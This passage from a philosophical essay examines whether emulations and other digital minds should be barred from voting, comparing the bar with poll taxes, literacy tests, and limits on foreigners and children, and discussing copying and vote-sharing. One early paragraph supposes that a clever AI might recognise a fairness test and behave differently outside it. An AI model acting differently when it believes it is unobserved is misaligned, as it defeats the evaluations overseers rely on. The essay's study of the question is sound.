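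One doubt about whether an AI system has the first power is that it might follow fair rules only while it gains from them, yet behave identically to a system that cares about fairness. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar answer that the two would behave differently if circumstances changed. One could put a system through simulated votes, with it sometimes in the majority and sometimes in the minority, and see whether it acts consistently. They admit that a clever system might recognise the test and behave differently outside it. This is a serious difficulty for a registrar, though nobody can run the experiment on human voters.

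For the second power, they imagine an artist who is devoted to her work and does not care whether it makes her happy. Rawls would still say she has a conception of the good. An AI without feelings could be devoted to scientific inquiry in the same way, and could use money or legal rights to pursue it. They also argue against adding feeling as a further condition. Suppose an AI already has both powers, and an upgrade gives it the faint sentience of a shrimp. If feeling were required, the AI would go from having the standing of a chair to being a full citizen, even though it had gained no new abilities.

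Some readers will object that a being that feels nothing loses nothing when others outvote it. The example of the artist doesn't fully answer this objection, because she has feelings even if she ignores them. But the objection matters less for Ruth's emulation, which has both powers if Ruth does and may well have her feelings too.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reject identical rights, but they write that artificial persons would be entitled to "full political enfranchisement". They also ask, without answering, how many votes a being should have if it can duplicate itself and merge with its duplicates. Leaving that question open is consistent with full enfranchisement only if enfranchisement can mean something other than one vote for each copy.

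They wonder whether humans and artificial persons might live under separate constitutions and deal with each other as separate peoples do. Digital minds could then govern themselves without voting in the human state. This seems workable for minds that live mostly apart from humans, but Ruth's emulation shares Ruth's friends, city and power grid. If the human state kept control of the data centres, the emulation would be voting in a country whose territory belonged to another state.

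The bar would wrong nobody today if Howells-Whitaker and Lazar are right that current systems lack the moral powers. But they hold that people can choose whether to create beings with those powers, and that once such a being exists, a state cannot choose whether to respect it as a person.

### Emma and her maker

A defender of the bar can argue that Ruth still has her vote and that a second one for her emulation would count the same opinions twice, but this argument does not apply to Emma. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, the philosophers Adam Bradley and Bradford Saad imagine a company called OpenMind that builds her in 2080 from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. She begins as an average of all of them and becomes coherent only after long training, so she is not an emulation of any one person, and nobody else votes on her behalf.

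Bradley and Saad also remove most of the usual doubts. In their story, a well-established science of consciousness indicates that Emma has experiences as well as an ordinary adult's abilities. Her disenfranchisement is the last of ten wrongs they say OpenMind does her. They count it as a wrong because rational agents like her have a significant interest in having a say over arrangements that affect them. Emma is the hardest case for the bar because its defenders cannot call her incompetent or unfeeling, and can object to her in particular only because she runs on a computer.

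But OpenMind also does things to Emma that strengthen the case for the bar. It erases her memories and adjusts her goals whenever it dislikes her choices. When she begins to believe that humans should not dominate AI systems, OpenMind deletes the belief. It also gives her a strong aversion to reflecting on her own values. Then it sells copies of her all over the world. If each copy had a vote, OpenMind could do much to decide how they voted.

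Earlier electorates excluded people for a similar reason. In 1765 the English jurist William Blackstone defended property qualifications by arguing that very poor people had "no will of their own", because whoever they depended on would tell them how to vote. Britain eventually gave many of them the vote, and in 1872 it introduced the secret ballot, so that a landlord could no longer check how his tenants had voted. Secrecy protects tenants who have their own opinions, but it would not protect Emma, because OpenMind could change her opinion before she voted.

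Dependence was a poor reason to deny tenants the vote, but it is a good reason to deny it to Emma as long as OpenMind can edit her. Excluding her without restraining OpenMind would be unjust, though. When an employer threatens workers over their votes, the law punishes the employer and the workers keep their votes. The equivalent for Emma would be a law that forbids OpenMind from altering her political beliefs and withholds her vote only until an inspector can confirm that the altering has stopped.

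Even then, Emma would have the values OpenMind gave her. Human beings get many of their values from parents and schools, but they can usually question them later, whereas OpenMind has trained Emma not to. On one reading of Rawls, she might even lack the second moral power, because she never revises her view of the good. On that reading, a company could keep all its products out of the electorate by making them unreflective. But Rawls required only the capacity to revise such a view, not its use, which is how he included children. By that standard, Emma still qualifies if she could learn to examine her values, and a state that wanted to treat her fairly would make OpenMind let her learn.

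### Williams on the human prejudice

The English philosopher Bernard Williams denied that a preference for human beings needs to rest on humans having any superior property. His lecture *The Human Prejudice*, published posthumously in 2006, answers philosophers who compare such a preference to racism. Williams thinks it is enough that humans are important to one another, and he does not claim that they are important to the universe.

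He thinks people give different kinds of reasons for racism and for favouring humans. A racist who favours white people seldom says just "because he's white", and usually adds, falsely, that other people are lazy or stupid. But "because she's a human being" is by itself an intelligible reason to pull a stranger out of a river, and it does not depend on a false theory about anyone else.

Williams then imagines benevolent and fair-minded aliens who know far more than we do and conclude that the world would be better without us. He thinks a human who accepted their reasoning and helped them would have misunderstood the situation, and that the question to ask is "Which side are you on?" Someone who expects digital minds to take over could ask the same of any human who wants to give them the vote.

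Peter Singer, one of the philosophers Williams was answering, replied in 2009 that people ask this question in wars and ethnic conflicts, usually to make doubt look like treason. This is fair, although some conflicts do have sides, and an attack by aliens would be one of them. A better reason to hesitate is that loyalty justifies only some things. A mother may spend her savings on her own child instead of a stranger's, but she may not add ten points to her child's paper when she is marking an exam that both children took. A state that makes Ruth's emulation obey its laws is more like the examiner, because it is exercising power over the emulation. Its preference for humans does not give the emulation a reason to accept that power.

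It is also unclear whose side the emulation is on. It remembers Ruth's childhood and would presumably be as horrified by the aliens as she was. If the loyalty Williams defends comes from a shared life and history, the emulation has a large part of both. If it is loyalty to a biological species, the emulation falls outside it, but so would Ruth's own mind if surgeons gradually replaced her neurons with artificial ones. Few people would want to take away her vote once all of them had been replaced.

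### Agreements between unequal parties

Contractarians hold that justice consists of rules that people would agree to because everybody gains from them. David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) defends a well-known version of this view. On this view, the bar might be justified without a theory of human importance. The argument would be that humans have no reason to accept terms that let copies of digital minds outvote them, so they don't owe digital minds those terms.

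In 1751 David Hume imagined rational creatures who lived among us but were too weak ever to resist us. He thought we should treat them gently but would not, strictly speaking, owe them justice. Ruth's emulation could be in this position if a company could switch it off at any time. Hume added that Europeans had been tempted to see American Indians this way, and had thrown off all restraints of justice towards them. It is therefore uncomfortable to defend the bar with a theory on which people lose their claims because they are easy to dominate.

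The theory is also dangerous for humans. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar recall that Rawls thought principles of justice apply among people who are roughly equal in power and need one another's cooperation. Artificial persons might be able to multiply easily, live indefinitely and meet their own needs with electricity and hardware. If they eventually stopped needing human cooperation, contractarian reasoning would give them no more reason to include us than Hume's stronger party had to include the weaker.

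Humans who expect power to shift toward digital minds have a reason to bargain while they still control the hardware. They might offer votes to a limited number of digital minds if those minds accept limits on copying. The agreement would be more stable if the minds had a sense of justice as well as an interest in the bargain, since they would then keep to it after power had shifted. Under a bar on all digital minds, they would get nothing in exchange for obeying the law. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar describe a similar offer to AI workers, who would add to society's wealth and receive none of it, and say such terms "are not terms of cooperation".

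### Copying a woman who already votes

Neither Williams's appeal to loyalty nor the contractarian bargain depends on Ruth and her emulation thinking differently. The two do differ, and the largest difference is that engineers can easily copy the emulation.

The difference is not quite between two kinds of voter, however, because Ruth started the copying. She could order more emulations to get more votes, which would make her a bigger threat to the next election than a single emulation that had agreed never to copy itself. The bar would remove the threat by giving none of the emulations a vote, but so would a rule that allowed one vote for each original mind. Under that rule, all 1,500,000 copies in the copying example would share one vote with the mind they came from, and the electorate would be 1,000,001.

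Under this rule, if Ruth and three emulations decide by majority how to cast their single vote, the emulations can overrule her, and she loses a vote she had used for twenty years. It might be better to let her keep the vote for life and leave it to one emulation when she dies. Few people would object to one such case. But suppose 10,000 of the state's 1,000,000 human voters died each year, each left a vote to an emulation, and young people took their places. After a century, there would be as many emulations voting as humans. So digital minds can outnumber human voters even if nobody makes extra copies, because digital minds don't die.

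The rule also works badly for Emma, who has thousands of originals and could not sensibly be made to share a vote with all of them. If the law instead treated each new blend as an original, a company with only 20 scans could combine them, two or more at a time, in 1,048,555 different ways. Many of the blends would probably think alike, and a registrar who looked only for exact copies would miss them. The bar has the advantage here because it is much easier to administer than any test of similarity. A state could also avoid the problem by licensing the creation of all new minds, including copies and blends.

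The possibility of editing separates Ruth from her emulation less sharply than it may seem. Advertisers and campaigns already try to change what Ruth thinks, but they have to do it through what she sees and hears, and she can turn off the television. Someone with access to the emulation's files could remove one opinion and leave everything else alone, and the emulation might never notice. Whether its vote is its own therefore depends on who has that access. If only the emulation had access and it kept a record of every change, it could be harder to manipulate than Ruth.

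### The comparison with racial supremacy

Shulman and Bostrom, who raised the comparison with a doctrine of racial supremacy, also hold that what a mind runs on does not by itself change its moral status. If Ruth and her emulation think and feel the same way, the emulation matters as much as she does, even though it runs on chips rather than neurons. Philosophers call this principle substrate non-discrimination. If the principle is right, being digital is no better a reason for ranking the emulation below Ruth than being Black would be for ranking one woman below another.

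The principle is easier to accept than to apply, because it compares minds that have the same experiences but gives no way to identify them. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, whose work Howells-Whitaker and Lazar discuss, argues that consciousness depends on biological mechanisms and that computation alone is not enough. If he is right, Ruth's emulation feels nothing, and one can accept the principle and still deny that Ruth and her emulation matter equally. He may be mistaken, but his view is a scientific claim supported by arguments, so it would be wrong to call it a prejudice like racism.

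There is still reason to be careful with such claims. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar recall that philosophers helped to exclude whole groups of people by denying that they could really reason. They do not accuse today's sceptics of the same thing, since the case for AI persons is much less obvious than the case for human equality. But people who denied that others could reason often gained from doing so, and a state that rented out emulations, or taxed the firms that did, would also gain from concluding that emulations felt nothing.

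Shulman and Bostrom add that equal moral status does not require identical treatment. Ruth's baby matters as much as Ruth but cannot vote. Similarly, a state could forbid the emulation from copying itself without limiting how many children Ruth has, because copying, unlike having children, could swing the next election. Racial supremacists, by contrast, rank people first and then look for differences to justify the ranking.

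The same bar could therefore have some supporters who regard digital minds as equals who have to wait because nobody can control copying yet, and others who regard them as tools. Weinstock's method of imagining that the harm is absent helps to tell these supporters apart. Suppose engineers found a reliable way to stop anyone from copying or editing Ruth's emulation. People who supported the bar because they feared swamping would have no reason to exclude this emulation, and could be expected to say so. Maynard's comparison with a hammer would be unaffected, because it does not depend on copying.

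If the emulation thinks and feels as Ruth does, anyone who would exclude it even if it could no longer be copied or edited would hold a view close to the doctrine that Shulman and Bostrom describe. Williams's followers would reject this comparison, because they rank humans first only from a human point of view and do not claim that digital minds are inferior. But whichever of these reasons the legislators had, the emulation would pay Ohio's taxes and obey its laws, and unlike Ruth it would have no vote.

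## What the accepted limits share and whether the bar shares it

A settled foreigner in Ohio also pays taxes and obeys the law without a vote, and so does a 17-year-old with a summer job. If their exclusion is to support the bar, whatever justifies it has to be true of the bar as well. Courts and philosophers have suggested six features that might do this, and the limits have them in very different combinations. (A "yes" always counts in a limit's favour.)

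| Limit | Tracks a trait relevant to voting | Offers a path to the vote | Leaves a vote or representative elsewhere | Is not aimed at how they would vote | Replaces an individual test that would be worse | Does not mark them as inferior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting age of 18 | Partly | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hungary's automatic exclusion under guardianship | Partly | Rarely | No | Yes | No | No |
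| Citizenship, where settled residents can naturalise | Disputed | Yes | Usually | Yes | No | Yes |
| Latvia's non-citizen status | Disputed | Yes, but slow at first | No | Disputed | No | Disputed |
| Estonia's local rule of 2025 | Disputed | Yes | Not for the stateless | Disputed | No | Yes |
| Thirty days' residence | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Texas's rule on soldiers | Partly | Yes, on leaving the army | Yes | No | No | Yes |
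| Tuscaloosa's city boundary | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Britain's former 15-year limit abroad | Partly | Yes | Rarely | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New Caledonia's frozen roll | Partly | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Hawaii's ancestry rule | Disputed | No | Yes | Yes | No | Disputed |
| The bar on digital minds | Disputed | No | No | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |

The voting age tracks competence well in small children and badly in 17-year-olds. Parents can vote with their children in mind, but nobody can make them do so, so it is doubtful that children have a representative. For citizenship, the relevant trait is membership of the people, which Germany's Constitutional Court thought is what qualifies someone to vote. Bauböck would instead ask how far a person's life depends on the country. Citizenship also involves individual tests, because an official examines each applicant for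 naturalisation.

Latvia and Estonia gave reasons for their limits that had nothing to do with how the excluded people would vote, but both had cause to worry about those votes. Critics said that Latvia treated its non-citizens as second-rate. The justices disagreed about Hawaii's rule. Kennedy thought it demeaned everyone it left out, and Stevens thought it returned some self-government to people who had lost it.

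The bar's defenders can say that being digital is relevant to voting because it makes copying possible, and critics can answer that it is no evidence of any particular mind's judgement or ties. The bar is aimed at how digital minds would vote if the worry is that copies would vote alike, but not if the worry is how many copies there would be. An individual test might be worse than the bar if registrars had to detect edited minds and near-copies, but not if they only had to consult a reliable register of copies. Whether the bar marks digital minds as inferior depends on who supports it and why.

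The bar on digital minds clearly gives them no path to the vote and leaves them no vote elsewhere. Every other limit in the table offers a path or leaves a vote elsewhere, except Hungary's, which the European Court of Human Rights ruled against. Hungary's limit offered a path only to the few people who regained full legal capacity.

### The poll tax

Adding a path to the vote would not be enough to make the bar legitimate, because some discredited limits had one. Virginia charged residents aged 21 and over a poll tax of $1.50 a year, and let them vote in state elections only if they had paid it for the three previous years. Someone who had never paid could qualify by paying $4.50, far less than it costs to naturalise in the United States today, even after inflation. But people had to pay at least six months before the election, and those who owed no tax on personal property had to ask officials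 to assess them for the poll tax.

In *Harper v. Virginia Board of Elections* (1966), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down Virginia's poll tax by six votes to three. Virginia had argued that if a state can charge everyone the same fee for a driving licence, it can do the same for voting. Justice Douglas answered that a state may set qualifications for voters, but that wealth is not one, because it "is not germane to one's ability to participate intelligently in the electoral process".

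On paper, Virginia's poll tax had several of the features in the table. The Twenty-Fourth Amendment had already abolished poll taxes in federal elections, so people who did not pay could still vote for president and Congress. The tax applied to every race, and anyone could escape the exclusion by paying. Virginia had adopted it to keep Black citizens from voting, as the Court had said in an earlier case, but Douglas did not rely on this. The Court struck down the tax because paying it had nothing to do with voting well.

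The dissenters thought it did. Justice Harlan, joined by Justice Stewart, wrote that Americans had long believed that people with property have a deeper stake in their community and are more responsible and better educated. He added that even a small tax might weed out people who did not care enough about public affairs to pay it. Most of the early colonies had required voters to own property for similar reasons. Owning property also served as a proxy for responsibility, since nobody would have wanted officials to grade each citizen's. And a poor man could still gain the vote, at least in theory, by saving up and buying land. Harlan admitted that such views "ring hollow on most contemporary ears", but thought that voters and legislators should be the ones to abandon them.

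Justice Black argued from accepted limits almost exactly as a defender of the bar would. He wrote that every voting law treats some people differently and that states had always excluded the young, convicted criminals and the insane. He could also point to the Court's unanimous 1937 decision upholding Georgia's poll tax. The poll tax was therefore itself an accepted limit, at least legally, for 29 years.

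### Literacy tests

In June 1957 Louise Lassiter, a Black citizen of North Carolina, applied to register in Northampton County. State law required voters to be able to read and write any section of the state constitution in English. She refused to take the test, and the registrar turned her away. She argued that a state may not distinguish between literate and illiterate citizens at all. Gillman, Graber and Whittington note in *Lassiter v. Northampton County Bd. of Elections* that she did not accuse the officials of using the test to discriminate by race, partly because the law was so new.

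The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected her argument in 1959. Justice Douglas, who later wrote the poll tax opinion, listed literacy with residence, age and criminal record as factors a state could consider. He conceded that illiterate people may be intelligent voters, but said that Americans debated campaign issues in newspapers and books, so a state might reasonably conclude that only people who could read them should vote.

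Of the condemned limits, the literacy test probably had the best claim to track a relevant trait. Nineteen states had a version of it in 1959, and many left much to the registrar's judgment. Mississippi required applicants to give a "reasonable interpretation" of a section of the state constitution. Georgians who could not pass the reading test could qualify by answering 20 out of 30 questions, including one on the names of the local judge and the solicitor general. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a Louisiana test because it gave registrars almost unlimited discretion, which they had used to keep Black citizens from voting.

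Congress then banned the tests everywhere, including in states that had applied them fairly. The 1970 ban was at first a five-year suspension, according to Oxford University Press' *Oregon v. Mitchell*. Congress had concluded that only a nationwide ban would prevent racial discrimination in voting, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld it. Congress made the ban permanent in 1975, according to EBSCO's *U.S. Congress Bans Literacy Tests for Voting*.

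This history weakens any defence of the bar based on competence, but it supports a defence based on limiting registrars' discretion. A registrar who had to decide whether each digital mind was competent or independent would have as much discretion as Louisiana's registrars had, and could abuse it in the same way. The bar leaves almost nothing to the registrar's judgement, which may be its best feature. However, a rule based on the number of copies would also leave little room for abuse if the register was accurate.

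States still require foreigners to pay a fee and pass a test much like a literacy test before naturalising, as Latvia does. The usual explanation is that a state may set conditions for joining the people but may not test those who already belong. Accordingly, the federal ban on literacy tests, now in the U.S. Code's *Supplemental Provisions*, protects only citizens. A state could therefore test digital minds that applied for citizenship without repeating what North Carolina did to Lassiter, as long as those who passed could vote.

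### Whether any feature is enough, or necessary

The other four features are not enough to justify a limit either. The sergeant in El Paso could presumably still vote in Alabama, yet Texas lost its case. Hungary was not trying to influence elections when it excluded Alajos Kiss, but it lost too. Property qualifications spared officials an individual test that would have been worse, and they are no longer accepted. Nobody thought that Canadians who had lived abroad for six years were inferior, but Canada's Supreme Court still protected their right to vote.

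A feature could be necessary to justify an exclusion without being enough to justify it. Sparing people a worse individual test is clearly not necessary, since naturalisation is itself an individual test. A vote elsewhere isn't necessary either, because infants have no vote anywhere. A path to the vote looks more important, but few people would say that the state wrongs a man in a permanent coma by not sending him a ballot, even though he will never vote.

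It does seem necessary that a limit rest on something relevant to voting. A state that excluded people born on a Tuesday could not justify doing so, even if it offered them a vote in some other election. It is also hard to find a limit that marks people as inferior and that anyone would now defend. It is less clear whether a limit may ever be aimed at how people would vote, because New Caledonia's freeze was meant to preserve a political balance and French courts have upheld it.

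A combination of features may be more informative than any single one. When courts have upheld a limit, the people it excluded have nearly always had either a path to the vote or a vote in other elections. The clearest exception is Denmark's exclusion of two men without legal capacity, but a judge had examined each man's situation. The bar gives digital minds no path to the vote, no vote in other elections and no individual examination by a judge.

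The bar's defenders could reply that a new danger may justify a new kind of limit. They may be right, since no earlier state faced voters whom someone could copy within hours. But their case would then rest on the danger, and the accepted limits would add little support as precedents.

### If the precedents are unjust

Some people think the accepted limits are wrong. Biddulph and her colleagues would give every child the vote, and Ceva and Mazzola think a settled foreigner without a vote lacks authority that her neighbours have over her. If they are right, anyone who defends the bar by citing these exclusions is using one injustice to excuse another. The objection also matters to people who are unsure. Someone who is only 70 per cent confident that excluding settled foreigners is fair can be at most 70 per cent confident in an argument that depends on that claim.

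Defenders of the argument can fall back on limits that hardly anyone questions. A tourist who spends a week in Mexico does not expect to vote there, and a newborn could vote only if a parent filled in the ballot. As long as some limit of this kind is legitimate, the weak version of the argument still holds, and a limit is not wrong merely because it excludes a whole category.

But even these exclusions are hard to justify. According to Angell, the most inclusive form of the all-affected principle, which Goodin has defended, would give virtually everyone in the world a vote on everything. Goodin presents this as an ideal and concedes that it may be wildly impractical. The all-subjected principle would also give tourists a vote, because they have to obey the law of the country they are visiting. Its supporters have offered several reasons for excluding tourists, but Angell argues that all these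 reasons fail.

The political theorist Claudio López-Guerra suggested that tourists should not vote because they would help elect officials whose later decisions would not bind them. Angell replies that this doesn't explain why tourists should not vote before they arrive, on the laws that will apply during their stay. López-Guerra later proposed that only people whose lives a state's laws regularly govern should vote there. If laws govern a person's life by hindering what that person wants to do, a would-be burglar has a stronger claim to vote than his law-abiding neighbour.

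Perhaps the right to vote should depend on how long someone is subject to the law. Angell imagines an American tourist, Donald, who is in Mexico during a referendum on whether to keep some disputed laws in force for the next three weeks. If Donald stays all three weeks, the result binds him for just as long as it binds any Mexican. David Owen, another theorist, would give short-term visitors a vote with less weight. But if weight depends on how long the law will bind a person, women's votes should count for more than men's, because women live longer.

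Owen's proposal would have an even stranger effect on digital minds. Suppose a human voter can expect to live another 40 years and an emulation to run for another 400. If votes were weighted by expected time under the law, the emulation's would count ten times as much, so a rule meant to keep tourists from having too much influence would make digital minds the most powerful voters in the state. The vote of a copy that its owner planned to delete next month would count for almost nothing, although deletion would affect the copy more than any law affects Donald.

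The usual reasons for excluding children have similar problems. The political theorist Matt Whitt suggests as a reason that children have different legal obligations from adults. Angell answers that unemployed people do not have to pay income tax either, and that severely disabled adults may also have fewer obligations overall. Courts cannot prosecute children, but Angell notes that the law still gives them rights, so they are still subject to it. A legislature that adopted Whitt's reason could also exempt digital minds from a few duties and then cite the exemption as grounds for denying them the vote.

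Angell takes it as given that tourists and infants should not vote, and looks for a principle that explains why. On his life plan principle, Donald has no vote in Mexico because Mexican laws do not affect the central plans of his life. A German who falls in love with the Lofoten islands and keeps returning for longer stays might eventually deserve a vote in both Germany and Norway. Some ten-year-olds might qualify too, and Angell is happy with that.

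A defender of the bar could copy Angell's method. Most people today would probably feel that software should not vote, and the defender could treat that intuition as fixed and look for a principle to fit it. However, intuitions about an exclusion are better evidence when the people who hold them have been, or could be, excluded themselves. This is true of the limits on tourists and infants, since almost anyone can be a tourist and everyone has been an infant. But only humans have so far been asked about digital minds, and men were once just as sure that women should not vote.

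If Angell is right, the exclusions that are hardest to question give the bar very little support. They would justify excluding a digital mind that had no plans of its own or was only passing through on a short job, but not an emulation with settled plans in Ohio. His principle doesn't solve the problem of swamping, because each of the 1,500,000 copies in the copying example could have plans that the state's laws affect. Angell leaves open how much influence each person with a claim to vote should have, a question that matters most for copies.

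### Humans who could duplicate themselves

Shulman and Bostrom suggest testing a proposed rule for digital minds by asking whether we could endorse it for other minds in similar circumstances. This test does not depend on any existing limit. They imagine people who can have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a biochemical reactor. Societies would probably restrict how fast such people could reproduce. They might require parents to put up enough money for each child in advance, or issue a limited number of permits.

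At one baby every five minutes, a single household would have 1,500,000 children in a little over 14 years, and the oldest would reach voting age about four years later. A sensible state would have shut down the reactor long before then. If it hadn't, it would find it very hard to justify permanently denying all of them the vote, since they would have grown up to hold different opinions, as other children do.

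Exact duplicates would be more dangerous to an election than these children, because they could vote at once and would probably vote alike. Shulman and Bostrom suggest a rule requiring the creator to share her voting power with her duplicates. Most people would probably accept such a rule for humans. If so, it is hard to call the same rule for digital minds prejudice.

The bar does much worse on this test. Suppose only people born in one valley could duplicate themselves, and most of them never did. A law that took the vote from everyone born in the valley would prevent any trouble with duplicates, but it would also disenfranchise thousands of people who had never duplicated themselves. Most people would surely want a law about duplicates instead.

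A critic could object that the test depends on a poor comparison, because human duplicates would need food and somewhere to live, and nobody could edit their opinions overnight. The point about editing is fair, but the comparison can include it. If an employer could rewrite the beliefs of people from the valley while they slept, a state might reasonably suspend their votes until it had stopped the employer, but it would have no reason to exclude people whose beliefs no employer could rewrite.

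### Sharing one vote

An original and its copies could share one vote in two ways. In the copying example, the original and its 1,500,000 copies could decide by majority how to cast the vote, or each of the 1,500,001 minds could cast its own 1/1,500,001 of a vote. Either way, they have one vote in total, alongside the humans' 1,000,000.

With only one family of copies, the two methods give the same result whenever there are two candidates and every human votes. Because there are 1,000,000 human voters, the gap between the candidates' human votes is an even number. If the gap is two or more, the copies' single vote cannot close it, whether or not they divide that vote among themselves. If the humans tie, the candidate most of the copies prefer wins under both methods.

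The two methods can elect different candidates when there are many families. Suppose that 20,000 digital minds each make 99 copies, forming 20,000 families of 100. In every family, 60 members prefer candidate A and 40 prefer B. The humans prefer B by 505,000 to 495,000. If each family casts one joint vote, A gets all 20,000 and wins by 515,000 to 505,000. If each mind casts a hundredth of a vote, the families add 12,000 to A's total and 8,000 to B's, and B wins by 513,000 to 507,000.

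Joint voting turns a modest majority within each family into a unanimous bloc, much as most American states give all their electors to the presidential candidate who wins the state. Fractional votes seem better because they avoid this and let a copy that disagrees with its family have its own view counted. Joint votes suit families whose members still think alike, and Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related instances of an AI might hold other rights collectively, such as intellectual property rights. They compare this to holding a person responsible for what she did earlier in life.

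It also matters who has to share. If a law made every copied mind share its vote, a company could steal votes by copying its opponents. It could copy Ruth's emulation 99 times without permission and edit the copies to support the other side. Her emulation would then keep a hundredth of a vote, and the edited copies would control the rest. Shulman and Bostrom avoid this by making the creator share its own vote instead. But a company has no vote to divide, so its copies would have none either. That would remove the company's reason for making them, but it would also leave 1,500,000 minds without a vote through no fault of their own.

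The idea has also circulated outside philosophy. In the online discussion *ideas wanted democracy in an em world* ("em" is short for emulation), one participant proposed that anyone who makes a copy, "electronic or flesh", should divide their voting power with it, so that the total never grows. Another asked what would happen to someone who had made 100 clones before the authorities stopped him, since a hundredth of his property and of his basic income might be too little to live on. That is a problem for dividing money but not for dividing votes, because people don't need voting power to survive.

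If the words "or flesh" cover ordinary children, a couple with three children would have two votes between five people, or two fifths of a vote each, and their grandchildren would have less. Hardly anyone would accept this. Parents create their children and often pass on their politics to them, but children grow up to make up their own minds. For the same reason, copies should share a vote only while they remain alike, as the reasoning in *Carrington* also suggested.

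The same discussion considered whether an emulation running ten times faster than a human should have ten votes, since a four-year government would last 40 years from its point of view. Someone answered that if emulations can buy speed, the extra votes would give the rich more power, which would in effect bring back the property qualification.

### A rule about duplication

Unlike the bar, which excludes minds for being digital, vote-sharing applies only to minds that have been copied. It would also apply to humans if they learned to copy themselves, and Ruth's emulation would have a full vote as long as nobody copied it. A digital mind could comply with vote-sharing by not making copies, but it could do nothing to comply with the bar.

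A rule about duplication does better on most of the six features. Copying is relevant to voting because it makes swamping possible. The copies keep a share of a vote, and they also have a path to a full one if the state lets them qualify separately once they have become independent. Humans could face the same rule, so it need not mark anybody as inferior. Because the rule depends on copies being alike, it is somewhat open to the complaint that it targets how people vote, but it would apply whichever candidate the copies preferred.

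It does treat some minds differently because of how they came to exist, and Bostrom and Shulman hold that origins make no difference to moral status. But they would still allow a limit on the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, to remove the incentive to make them. They also concede that non-discrimination principles may have to give way a little for a society to find arrangements that most people can accept. Someone could stretch that concession to cover the bar by arguing that human voters would never accept anything less. But the bar would then be a political compromise that digital minds had no part in agreeing to.

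The bar would still be easier to enforce than a rule that makes copies share a vote. To apply that rule, the state would have to find the copies, and an owner might hide them on servers abroad. Copies that the state failed to identify could swamp the electorate.

But humans who could secretly duplicate themselves would create the same difficulty. Before registering anyone, their state would probably require proof that the person had not been duplicated, and anyone without it would have to wait. The state would not exclude everyone who could duplicate, because if all humans had the ability, nobody would be left to vote. A human electorate can consider such a rule for digital minds only because none of its own members would lose the vote.
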